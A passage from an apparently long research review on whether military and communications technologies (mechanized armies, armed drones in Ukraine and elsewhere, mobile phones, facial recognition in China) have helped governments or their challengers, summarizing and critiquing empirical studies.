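Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, studied how long civil wars last rather than who wins them, and found that they last longer when the government's army is more mechanized. Their reasoning overlaps with Lyall and Wilson's. A mechanized army that lacks information has to choose between indiscriminate violence, which loses it public support, and "allowing enemy combatants to operate with relative impunity". They also argue that using infantry, vehicles and aircraft together takes skill, and that poorly coordinated armies that attempt it may help the rebels.

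A longer war harms everyone, but Aronson and colleagues found that it doesn't necessarily favour the insurgents. So even if vehicles prolong wars, they might delay the government's victory without preventing it. Causation could also run the other way, since a government in a long war has time and reason to buy more vehicles.

### Fewer shootings from inside a tank

Much of the case against vehicles rests on the assumption that they lead soldiers to harm civilians. Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?*, tested this with data from Iraq for 2004 to 2008. They compared the level of mechanization in each district and month, measured down to the battalion, with the civilian casualties that American and British troops caused. Units with more armoured vehicles caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Earlier research had focused on air strikes, but ground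 troops caused 62 percent of the incidents in which the coalition harmed civilians.

Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* estimates that the difference probably spared hundreds of Iraqis, and gives several reasons for it. Infantry who come under fire in the open have to shoot back at once at wherever they think the enemy is, and if they are losing they may call in artillery or helicopters. The crew of an armoured vehicle is safer and can take longer to decide, so its commander can check a target before the gunner fires. The vehicle's stabilized machine gun is also more accurate than one that a soldier carries. The argument assumes that insurgents have no modern anti-tank missiles and that the crew wants to obey the laws of war, so it would not apply to an army that set out to terrorize a population.

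American and British units rotated through Iraq on a schedule, so the number of vehicles in a district often changed for reasons unrelated to events there. This makes the comparison more convincing than one between countries. But commanders could still choose to send heavier units to particular places, so it isn't a randomized experiment. It also covers two rich, well-trained armies in one war, and Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, calls the statistical findings suggestive.

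In a second study, Van Wie and Walden looked at whether such units could win. Their main example is an American armoured brigade that went to Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and carried out close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used tanks and infantry fighting vehicles to clear neighbourhoods and fight off counter-attacks. It then set up 12 outposts around the city and sent out more patrols on foot, and over nine months the violence steadily fell. Van Wie and Walden conclude that heavy vehicles help while insurgents are strong enough to hold ground. Once the insurgents have gone into hiding, they conclude, the vehicles matter less and tips from residents become decisive.

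The example is also consistent with MacDonald's emphasis on politics. In the autumn of 2006, Sunni tribal leaders around Ramadi turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq and began working with the Americans, so violence might have fallen sharply under any competent brigade there at the time. Still, Ramadi makes it hard to argue that a heavily mechanized unit can't gather information. At most, such a unit may tend not to do so until its crews are ordered out of their vehicles.

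### Whom each side kills

*Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) extended the question about civilians to conflicts around the world from 1989 to 2016. Mehrl counted the civilians each side killed deliberately and measured mechanization as armoured fighting vehicles per 100 ground soldiers. The statistical model compares each pair of government and rebel group with itself over time, which removes the influence of factors that stay roughly constant, such as terrain and military culture. Mehrl left out the 1994 genocide in Rwanda because its scale and causes were so unlike those of the other killings.

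Lyall and Wilson's mechanism implies that a more mechanized army should kill more civilians because it can't tell them from rebels. But vehicles also make an army stronger, and civilians tend to cooperate with the side they expect to win, so a stronger army has less need to coerce them. Mehrl had no firm prediction about which effect was larger. Rebels can easily identify government soldiers by their uniforms, so a loss of information on the government's side doesn't make rebels more violent. A loss of relative strength might, because rebels who can no longer persuade villagers to feed and hide them may use threats instead.

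Mehrl compared an army without armoured vehicles to one near the 90th percentile, with nearly five vehicles per 100 soldiers. The more mechanized army killed about 80 fewer civilians, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true effect could be zero or an increase. Rebels facing the more mechanized army killed about 190 more civilians in the basic model, and about 590 more after Mehrl controlled for population, income, type of government and the share of people in excluded ethnic groups. Both increases were statistically significant. Mehrl found no effect of mechanization on the number of civilians killed by accident in combat.

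The direction of the rebel result is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because adding four control variables tripled it. Mechanization changes slowly, and the comparison covers a far larger change than most armies make during a war. The source has figures only for odd-numbered years, so Mehrl had to fill in the others. Governments may also buy vehicles because rebels are becoming more violent, which would produce the same pattern even if the vehicles had no effect.

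If Mehrl is right about the cause, the extra killings are a sign that rebels are losing ground, so the vehicles favoured the government while making life more dangerous for civilians. But the study doesn't measure who won. Mehrl cites other research in which arms imports helped governments kill more rebels, after which rebels were more likely to stop fighting. In part of that research, though, imports raised the death toll where rebels were strong enough to fight in the open but made no difference where they were weak and avoided battle, as guerrillas do. That gives some support to Lyall and Wilson's basic idea that firepower is of little use against an enemy one can't find.

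### Owning a weapon and organizing around it

One objection to the idea that vehicles could hurt the army that owns them is that a general who finds tanks harmful can leave them in the depot, so owning them should never make the army worse off.

Lyall and Wilson argue that an army builds itself around its tanks, so they shape its structure even when they are left behind. An army that has spent twenty years preparing for tank battles in Europe has trained mechanics and gunners, bought fuel trucks and promoted officers who are good at that kind of war. It has fewer infantrymen than the same money could have provided, and few soldiers who speak the languages of the places where it might fight insurgents. How much this matters depends on how quickly the army can change, since one that learns slowly may lose the war first. The brigade in Ramadi changed within months, but it had American resources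 and three years of experience in Iraq.

The evidence doesn't establish that mechanization caused most of the decline in incumbents' success. The end of colonial rule probably explains a good part of it, and studies of civilian deaths give little sign that vehicles make armies more brutal. Still, an army designed to defeat other armies may be worse at finding people who are hiding among civilians. This narrower claim is compatible with Hariri and Wingender's finding that advanced weapons help dictators survive resistance movements, because soldiers don't need informers to find a crowd in the capital's main square.

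Buying tanks could therefore help a strong state against its neighbours and against protesters at home, but help the weaker side in a rural insurgency. The insurgents would gain without owning any vehicles, because the army would have fewer soldiers on foot and fewer contacts in the villages than it otherwise would. A forecaster in 1918 who considered only which side could afford the new machines would have expected them to help governments everywhere.

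## Cheap armed drones

Almost any armed group can now buy a drone, whereas few insurgents could ever afford a tank or a helicopter. Large armed drones, such as the American Predator and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off, stay in the air for many hours and fire guided missiles or bombs. Small ones include shop-bought quadcopters that drop grenades, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using live video from the drone's camera. An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. Hariri and Wingender's adoption curve for armed drones counts only governments, so it omits the spread of small drones among everyone else.

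### Large drones and the forces behind them

Besides the aircraft, the buyer of a large drone needs crews to control it from far away, intelligence officers to find targets, and a way to stop the enemy from shooting it down. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli disputed the common view that the spread of drones would shift military power between states.

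Both later joined a larger test of that view. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue that since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have made the air so deadly that aircraft survive only by hiding from enemy sensors while locating them. A drone can't do this alone. If they are right, the stronger side should use drones more, because it has the jammers, air defences and trained crews that drones depend on. The weaker side should use them more if drones are equalizers, especially when it is losing. They tested these predictions against the wars in Syria, western Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, which enthusiasts had cited as proof of a drone revolution.

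In Libya, the Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army. Observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November 2019. Haftar's forces had Russian short-range air defences, and the government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. In November 2019 Turkey sent the government surface-to-air missiles, which brought down Haftar's drones, and a powerful jamming system, which blinded his radars so that the government could resume its own strikes.

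Armenia and Azerbaijan spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion to Armenia's $638 million. When war broke out over Nagorno-Karabakh that year, Azerbaijan flew old An-2 light aircraft by remote control as bait. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, which gave away the radars' positions. Armenia did not turn to drones to make up for its weakness, and it fired ballistic missiles as a last resort. Azerbaijan's drones were no help in the decisive battle for the city of Shusha because of fog. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched there for five days through forests and ravines, then fought the defenders at close range.

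The evidence that drones widened the gap between a stronger state and a weaker one is convincing in the Azerbaijani case. Libya is harder to classify. Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones favoured the stronger side there too, but Haftar's side was stronger when the campaign began, and the Tripoli government held out. If we measure strength before the Turkish equipment arrived, a package that included drones saved the weaker side. The drones probably contributed little to this, since the government's earlier drones had failed without the missiles and jammers. Calcara and colleagues also relied largely on news reports and open-source assessments, and they studied only large drones.

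### Small drones and small groups

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones, in which anyone can buy the technology. For most of the twentieth century, scientific and military elites could keep nuclear weapons and radar to themselves because these were expensive, difficult to develop and secret. In the 1990s the US government deliberately shared the technologies behind the internet and the smartphone, and companies and hobbyists have been improving them since. Cronin argues that individuals and small groups can now mobilize people, strike from a distance and make complex systems work together, all of which used to require a national army.

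Cronin's main precedent is dynamite, a commercial invention of the 1860s that helped to start modern terrorism. It supports her argument but also suggests a limit to it. Revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881, but his successor tightened police control. A weapon can greatly increase the harm a small group does without improving its chances of taking power. Her position is compatible with much of what Calcara and colleagues found, because they studied who gains the upper hand in a military campaign.

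Armed groups' use of drones partly supports both arguments. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups occur in the Middle East and North Africa. Quadcopters are on sale almost everywhere, so if price and ease of use were enough, insurgents elsewhere should account for a larger share. Journalists may overlook attacks in remote places, but a more likely reason is that the region's most active groups have had Iran's help. Cold War guerrillas similarly depended more on superpower sponsors than on cheap rifles.

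Among weaker actors, Yemen's Houthi movement has achieved the most with armed drones. It killed 79 people at a Yemeni military training camp in 2020 with drones and missiles, according to the Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare*. From late 2023 its attacks on ships in the Red Sea led many shipping companies to send their vessels around Africa, and months of American and British air strikes did not stop the attacks. However, the movement had controlled Yemen's capital since 2014, so drones extended the reach of a group that was already strong at home.

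In January 2024, an Iraqi militia, Kataib Hezbollah, used a drone to kill three American soldiers at an outpost in Jordan. These were the first American deaths that officials attributed to an enemy drone. The United States bombed militia sites in response and kept its troops in the region.

Myanmar comes closer to what Cronin describes. After the 2021 military coup, resistance fighters bombed army posts with commercial drones they had modified, which helped them capture many towns from late 2023. The army then bought its own drones and jammers and took several towns back. Counts of attacks measure how often a group used drones, not what it won or lost.

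### Ukraine and Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had more than three times Ukraine's population and far more money and weapons. Calcara and colleagues, writing in the war's first months, warned that drones alone would not overcome such a disadvantage. They were thinking of aircraft like the TB2. Ukraine made only 3,000 to 5,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, according to Just Security.

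According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), Ukraine's output then grew from 800,000 military drones of all types in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, while the United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year. By late November 2026 the estimate for FPV drones alone had reached 8 to 9 million for the year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026).

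Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi (Romanenko 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). In June he put Ukraine's advantage in FPV drones at 1.5 to 1 (ArmyInform 2026, *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia*). The production figures imply a smaller lead, of about 1.1 or 1.2 to 1. All these numbers come from Ukraine, which wants to impress its allies with its own industry and alarm them about Russia's.

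Drones now cause most of the casualties, though the published shares measure different things:

- Over 95 percent of battlefield strikes come from drones, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Thomas (2026) quotes in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.
- Over 90 percent of Russian casualties come from drone attacks, according to estimates that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites in *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026).
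- 60 percent of Russian losses come from FPV drones alone, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

Drones plausibly caused about 90 percent of Russian casualties in the first ten months of 2026. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 Russian casualties from drones by late October. CSIS estimates total Russian casualties at 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, or 300,000 to 340,000 over the same period. If both are right, drones caused at least 89 percent of the total and perhaps all of it. Artillery and mines still kill people, so the Ukrainian count is probably somewhat high.

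CSIS also estimates that Russia lost two to three soldiers for every Ukrainian casualty during much of the war, and nearly eight in the first half of 2026. It attributes the change largely to Ukraine's drones. Russia had a net loss of about 400 square kilometres in April and May 2026. Jomini of the West (2026) reports in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* that Russia's net loss in the last week of November was its sixth in a row, but the smallest of the six.

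Drones deserve only part of the credit for Ukraine's defence. They can't explain how it survived the invasion, because by CSIS's figures it had retaken about 75,000 square kilometres by November 2022, when it had hardly any FPV drones. Western weapons have helped throughout. Russian commanders also send small, poorly trained squads forward to draw fire, and SpaceX limited Russia's access to its Starlink satellite service in early 2026. Both would have raised Russian losses even with fewer drones.

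Drones have most clearly made movement deadly for anyone. A "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometres wide runs along the front, and both sides' main offensives in early 2026 advanced 50 to 90 metres a day. Ukraine's most successful recent operation, Vivaldi, took months of preparation and gained 10 to 15 kilometres, according to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026). Ukrainian troops first cut off supplies to the Russian drone and jamming crews that the defence mainly relied on.

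Drones have therefore mostly favoured defenders. Ukraine has been on the defensive for most of the war, so drones have narrowed the gap between it and Russia, as Andreski's rule about defence would predict. The same advantage helps Russia keep the fifth of Ukraine it holds.

### Cost, skill, copying and people

The low price of drones matters most to groups that need few of them. A rebel group can buy a hundred FPV drones, at $300 to $400 each, for the price of a pickup truck. A long war between states takes so many drones that budgets and factories matter too. Buying 8 to 9 million costs $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion. If Ukraine used most of the drones it made in the first ten months of 2026, it used more than twenty for each casualty it counted.

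Long-range drones have suited the richer side better. Russia bought the Shahed, an Iranian drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on impact, and now makes its own version, the Geran. It launched more than 38,000 long-range drones and decoys between January and November 2025, according to CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West*. Ukraine responded with cheap interceptor drones, and Russia then began building about 3,000 faster, jet-powered Gerans a month to get past them (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month*).

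A person can learn to fly one drone with some practice, but using thousands of them well takes an organization. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) reports that one Russian army divided its 32 kilometres of front into sectors. The army gave a group of 293 people 560 drones a day to attack supply routes five to ten kilometres beyond the front line. By autumn 2025, the larger grouping that included this army had about 1,700 drone crews. *Inside Rubicon* (2026), from the same institute, reports that Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 in 2026, and that the quality of its recruits fell. Calcara and colleagues' emphasis on skilled personnel fits these cases well, even though they were writing about other drones.

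Drone innovations have spread quickly between Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine expanded its "Drone Line", a set of specialized units that strike deeper behind the front, in late 2024 and early 2025, and by summer 2025 Russia was testing a scheme of the same name. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds that Ukraine usually innovates first and that Russia often copies the idea and applies it on a larger scale. Both sides now fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. The Atlantic Council reports that Russia's Rubicon unit hunts Ukrainian drone crews, forcing them further from the front. Russia narrowed the gap in 2025 but achieved no breakthrough, and by mid-2026 the casualty figures favoured Ukraine more than before. A lead that lasts only months can change hands several times in one war, whereas Ngāpuhi's lead in muskets lasted about seven years.

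Drones also let an army hold ground with fewer people. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front that machines increasingly hold because soldiers are scarce. This helps the side with the smaller population, but only while the other side has no similar plans. Syrskyi expects Russia's drone forces to grow from 80,000 people to 165,500 in 2026 (Ukrinform, *Syrskyi*). If von Knebel is right that rulers once gave people the vote in exchange for military service, a weapon that makes two states more equal could also weaken the public in both by replacing soldiers, and fully autonomous weapons would take this much further.

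### How the verdict changed

A forecaster would have classified armed drones differently at different dates. The last row shows the position in December 2026.

| End of | Main evidence at the time | State against state | State against armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | American strikes with large drones | Concentrates | Concentrates |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan's victory; attacks by Islamic State and the Houthis | Concentrates | Equalizes a little |
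| 2023 | Deadlock in Ukraine; rebel gains in Myanmar | Little effect | Equalizes |
| 2026 | Millions of FPV drones in Ukraine; armies copying rebels | Equalizes, mainly in defence | Mixed |

*The drone revolution?* points out that in 2015 most studies of how well drones work concerned American interventions. These wars were very unusual because the United States was vastly stronger than its enemy and usually faced no serious air defences, so a forecaster could learn little from them about what would happen when both sides had drones.

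In 2020, it would have been controversial to say that drones had favoured the stronger side in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia. Azerbaijan was richer and better armed, but some commentators saw its drones as a "magic bullet" that any state could buy, and concluded that military power would spread. They were right that a middling state could now buy an air force cheaply. Someone who coded the case from the headlines, however, would probably have wrongly counted it as favouring the weaker side.

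Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, but its summer offensive that year failed. A few months later, Pettyjohn (2024) concluded in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not decide who won. The second conclusion still stands, since nobody has won. The Modern War Institute still makes a similar case, comparing drones to machine guns, tanks and bombers, which also became parts of larger military systems. But a weapon can shift the balance between two armies without transforming warfare.

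The verdicts changed partly because "drone" came to include a different weapon. Those who thought in 2015 that few states could use armed drones well were largely right about the Predator, but they would have been wrong about a $400 quadcopter. The number of drones also mattered. FPV drones existed in 2022, but a few thousand of them did not do what several million could do four years later. A forecaster who asked only whether each side had the technology would have missed the effect of those numbers.

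The 2026 assessment is not final, because armies have used FPV drones on a large scale for only about three years. Three years into Ngāpuhi's lead in muskets, an observer in the Bay of Islands would have had little reason to expect the stalemate that followed.

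## Mobile phones, the internet and digital surveillance

Mobile phones spread earlier and more widely than small drones, so researchers have had longer to study them. A phone can help either side in a conflict. Rebels and protesters can use it to organize, their neighbours can use it to inform on them, and governments can use it to listen in.

### More violence in Africa

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, studied whether mobile phone coverage made organized violence more likely in Africa, where many areas had never had landlines. They expected it would, because phones ease two problems for rebel groups. Members are tempted to leave the risks to others, and phones help leaders monitor them more closely. Rebels attacking a better-armed government also need distant groups to act at the right moment, which is easier to arrange by phone.

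Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres. In early 2007, 37 percent of the squares had some mobile phone coverage, and in 2008, 3.3 percent had at least one deadly event of organized violence. Controlling for population, income, mountains, earlier conflict and distance from the capital, they estimated that a square without coverage that was average in other respects had about a 1 percent chance of violence. They estimated that coverage added about half a percentage point in the basic model, and one to three points in models that accounted for differences between countries.

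Phone companies do not choose where to build at random, so the two political scientists also tried other methods. When they compared each square with itself from 2008 to 2010, they found that coverage raised the chance of violence by 1.2 percentage points. They then used the World Bank's score for each country's regulatory quality as an instrument for coverage, because good regulation encourages phone companies to compete and build. This gave an increase of 29 points, or 18 after they controlled for violence in neighbouring squares. Neither figure is believable when only 3.3 percent of squares had any violence. The score varies only between countries, which differ in many other ways, so the within-square estimate deserves more weight.

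A more basic objection is that phones may increase the reporting of violence rather than violence itself. The data come largely from news reports, and journalists hear more about places where people can call out. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that deaths usually get reported even without mobile coverage. They also mapped the violence in Sierra Leone's civil war, which journalists covered without local mobile service, and the map based on news reports looked similar to one based on a later household survey. The political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann calculated that reporting bias would have to be large to explain the whole result, but they think the true effect is probably substantially smaller than estimated.

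Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that phones favoured rebels over governments. The dataset includes attacks on civilians and fighting between non-state groups, and more fighting doesn't necessarily mean that rebels gained anything.

### Less violence in Iraq

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite in Iraq. Less than 10 percent of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile coverage at the start of 2004. Five years later, a single company, Zain, had more than 10 million subscribers. Shapiro and Weidmann matched the dates when Zain's towers went on air with 168,730 insurgent attacks on coalition and Iraqi government forces. The attack data come from the coalition's own military reports, which depend much less on phone coverage than news stories do.

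They first compared 63 districts month by month, looking at how attacks changed after a district gained towers. In their strictest model, 1.8 extra towers (one standard deviation) led to about one fewer attack the next month, a fall of 10 percent. Most versions of this estimate are statistically significant only at the weak 10 percent level, and the effect fades after about two months.

Their second comparison is more convincing. It covers the areas around 1,859 towers for 120 days before and after each one went on air. Some towers brought coverage to new areas, while others only added capacity where there was already coverage. If Zain had just been good at picking places where violence was about to fall, it should have fallen around both kinds of tower. It fell only around those that brought new coverage, by about 40 percent of the average level.

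The timing of tower construction also makes the results more credible. People who built the network told Shapiro and Weidmann that disputes over land titles and slow officials often determined when a tower went up, and that violence rarely did. But construction slowed nationally from August 2006 to July 2007, during some of the worst fighting, so the results depend on how well the models remove nationwide trends.

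Phones could have helped the coalition by letting soldiers track insurgents' phones and intercept their calls, and by letting residents pass on information without meeting anyone in person. The coalition advertised a telephone hotline as a way to "fight the war in secret". Shapiro and Weidmann reason that intercepts should reduce attacks across a district but not specifically around a new tower, because intercepts mainly help to catch senior insurgents who operate over a wide area. They expect tips to reduce attacks both across the district and around the tower.

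Attacks fell at both scales, and most in Sunni districts, where informing was especially dangerous, so Shapiro and Weidmann think tips mattered more than intercepts. This evidence is indirect, because an intercepted call could also lead soldiers to a bomb team near the tower, and the US military keeps its records of tips and intercepts secret.

Iraq's insurgents, however, seem to have thought that phones helped them. They attacked the country's water and electricity networks but spared its phone network, and they threatened companies that were slow to put up masts. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the Taliban destroyed towers and ordered companies to switch others off at night so that villagers could not call in tips. Iraq's insurgents may have misjudged their own interests, or phones may have helped them in ways that counting attacks does not measure, such as by making propaganda easier to spread.

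### Why both results can be right

Shapiro and Siegel suggest in *Coordination and security* that two competing effects explain such differences. Phones make it easier for a government's opponents to act together and for its supporters to help it. The balance depends on local conditions, especially on whether the government can use what it learns.

Whether new phone coverage increases or reduces attacks can depend on how many tips the army is able to act on, as a made-up example shows. Suppose coverage lets rebels in a district carry out 10 more attacks a year but also brings the army 40 more tips from villagers, and each tip the army acts on prevents one attack. Attacks then rise by 6 a year if the army can act on only one tip in ten, but fall by 10 if it can act on half.

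Both pairs of researchers explain the contrast between Africa and Iraq in much this way. The coalition in Iraq had well-equipped troops, eavesdropping technology and a tip line, while many African governments had little of this. The explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it by comparing African governments that could act on tips with those that could not.

### Protest during downturns

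Phones may also matter only when people already have a reason to act. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) compared protests in small areas within the same African countries as basic (2G) coverage spread from 1998 to 2012.

The study used lightning as an instrument for mobile phone coverage. Lightning damages phone equipment, so areas with more of it got coverage more slowly. Before mobile phones were available, lightning was not correlated with protest, which makes it more likely that lightning later affected protest only through phones.

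They found that phones increased protest during economic downturns but had no effect in good times. According to *Liberation Technology*, the two economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, when economic growth fell by one standard deviation, or about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The range reflects different ways of counting protests. The effect was stronger in cities, in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

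Survey data suggest that about half of the effect came from better information about how bad conditions were and half from easier coordination. Phones helped people judge whether others would turn out, which matters because protesting is safer in a large crowd.

This may help explain Pierskalla and Hollenbach's result. Their data cover 2008 to 2010, just after food riots across the continent and during a global recession, so they may have measured the effect of phones when it was unusually strong. The comparison is loose because their study is about armed violence and the other is mostly about protest.

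The period Manacorda and Tesei studied ends before most Africans had mobile internet. Microeconomic Insights reports that the later spread of 3G, which brought many people online, reduced confidence in governments worldwide and made incumbents less likely to win re-election. In Europe it increased support for extreme-right parties. The internet therefore seems to have hurt sitting governments where voters could remove them, but we can't infer much from this about dictatorships.

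### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

The number of protests doesn't show whether protesters got what they wanted. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has collected data on the outcomes of campaigns since 1900 that tried to remove a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts a campaign as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded.

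The rates have changed considerably over time:

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Average share of the population taking part at the peak | Nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Above 40% | About 2% | 30–35% |
| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% | 30–35% |
| 2000s | Above 40% | Lower than in the 1990s | 30–35% |
| 2010–2019 | Below 34% | 1.3% | More than half |

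Violent campaigns did even worse after 2010, with 8 percent succeeding. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) still gives a success rate below 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns since 2010, but this matches the 2020 figure and may not reflect the outcomes of newer campaigns.

The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, gives a much bleaker figure, that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The two numbers probably measure different things. Chenoweth's main data count a campaign that topples a dictator as a success even if another dictator takes over two years later, which would not be a victory for democracy.

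In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. They had become smaller, relied too much on street demonstrations instead of strikes, and more often tolerated violence at the margins, which gives governments an excuse for repression. Social media made it easy to gather a crowd quickly but did not create organizations that could plan, negotiate and keep going. It also made activists easier to watch. Chenoweth accepted that governments might have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest, but found this explanation less convincing.

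By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on governments' actions. Harvard Magazine reports that fewer members of the security forces now desert the rulers they serve. In 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on protesters demanding Slobodan Milošević's resignation, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such sympathies, purged officers of doubtful loyalty, shared intelligence with one another and borrowed troops from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Movements in Bahrain and Brunei failed even though 3.5 percent of the population took part, a level at which movements had almost always succeeded.

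Governments also seem to have changed how they use violence. According to Peace Science Digest, Chenoweth found that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. But mass killings of nonviolent protesters became rarer. Governments may have learned that a massacre can bring more people onto the streets, while a few killings may frighten others away.

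The success rate may have fallen partly because more campaigns were attempted. Sixty nonviolent campaigns began in 2000–2009 and 96 in 2010–2019. If just over 40 percent of the earlier group and 34 percent of the later group succeeded, that makes at least 24 successes and about 33. The second figure is probably too high because some of the later campaigns were still under way at the end of 2019. So protesters may have won about as many campaigns from each decade, while starting many more weak ones in the second.

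Chenoweth considered a statistical explanation of this kind but doubted it because armed campaigns were also failing more often. That evidence isn't decisive, since armed rebels faced separate problems, including the loss of Cold War sponsors.

### Facial recognition in China

Chenoweth's data can't isolate the effect of surveillance technology, but a study of China comes closer. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts. Of these, 28,023 were between public-security agencies, such as the police, and firms that make facial-recognition software. The study compares prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, quarter by quarter.

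When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its public-security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the averages and spreads the economists report, about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to it.

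Growing cities might have both more unrest and more money to spend on technology, so Beraja and colleagues used weather, which affects whether people gather, as an instrument for unrest. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Weather alone did not predict local unrest well, so this method relies heavily on combining it with unrest elsewhere.

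Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases reduced unrest by looking at weather that normally makes unrest more likely. They did not simply compare unrest before and after a purchase, because officials buy the most where they expect trouble. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose public-security agencies had already acquired more facial recognition. Similar systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This is good evidence that police use of the technology suppressed some unrest.

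Only a quarter of the incidents in the data were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, but the purchasing result holds for each type separately. The data come from news reports, and a police force that is good at surveillance may also be good at keeping incidents out of the news. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors generally don't target reports of local unrest. They also say their results do not mean China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

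Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Milošević fell partly because police refused to shoot, and a government needs fewer people on the street who might change sides if cameras can identify protesters for arrest later. Other governments can buy the technology too, and Chinese firms became three times as likely to start exporting after winning contracts that followed local unrest.

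### Did challengers gain first?

In a common two-stage account of these technologies, activists use a new tool before governments understand it, and governments then learn to block it or turn it against the activists. Egypt seems to fit the first stage. In January 2011 its government had no better response than to shut down mobile communications, and President Mubarak still resigned the next month. China's facial-recognition contracts fit the second.

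The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fits less well with the idea that phones and the internet gave challengers an early advantage. It peaked in the 1990s, just after the Soviet bloc collapsed, when few people in most countries had a mobile phone. Shapiro and Weidmann report that the number of mobile subscriptions reached half the world's population only in 2007. By then the success rate was already below its peak, and it fell further as smartphones spread.

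In Iraq, by contrast, the government side gained first, but the effect faded within about two months, possibly because the insurgents adapted. They launched more mortar and other long-range attacks in areas with new mobile coverage, which they could carry out without going where residents might report them.

The best evidence of an early gain for challengers comes from Africa, but it does not cover what happened next. Pierskalla and Hollenbach suggest that the increase in violence may be a short-term shock that economic growth later offsets, but their three years of data are too few to test this. Manacorda and Tesei leave open whether the effect on protest lasted after mobile internet arrived.

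The Chinese study shows governments responding to unrest within months, but it begins after the police had started buying facial recognition, so it can't show whether protesters had an advantage before that. The evidence that governments adapt is therefore stronger than the evidence that protesters gain at first, and none of these studies follows both stages in the same place. A direct test would extend Manacorda and Tesei's comparison beyond 2012 and separate countries that bought surveillance systems from those that did not. If the two-stage account is right, the extra protest that phones bring in a downturn should have shrunk first in the countries that bought these systems.

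## Industrial machinery, computers and the size of firms

Governments and protesters can own the same phones, and the advantage goes to whoever uses them better. Similarly, a large firm and a small one can buy the same machine at the same price, but the large firm spreads that price over more goods. Economists studying whether this helped large firms outgrow small ones in the United States can draw on census records from 1850 and tax records from 1918.

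### Fixed costs and economies of scale

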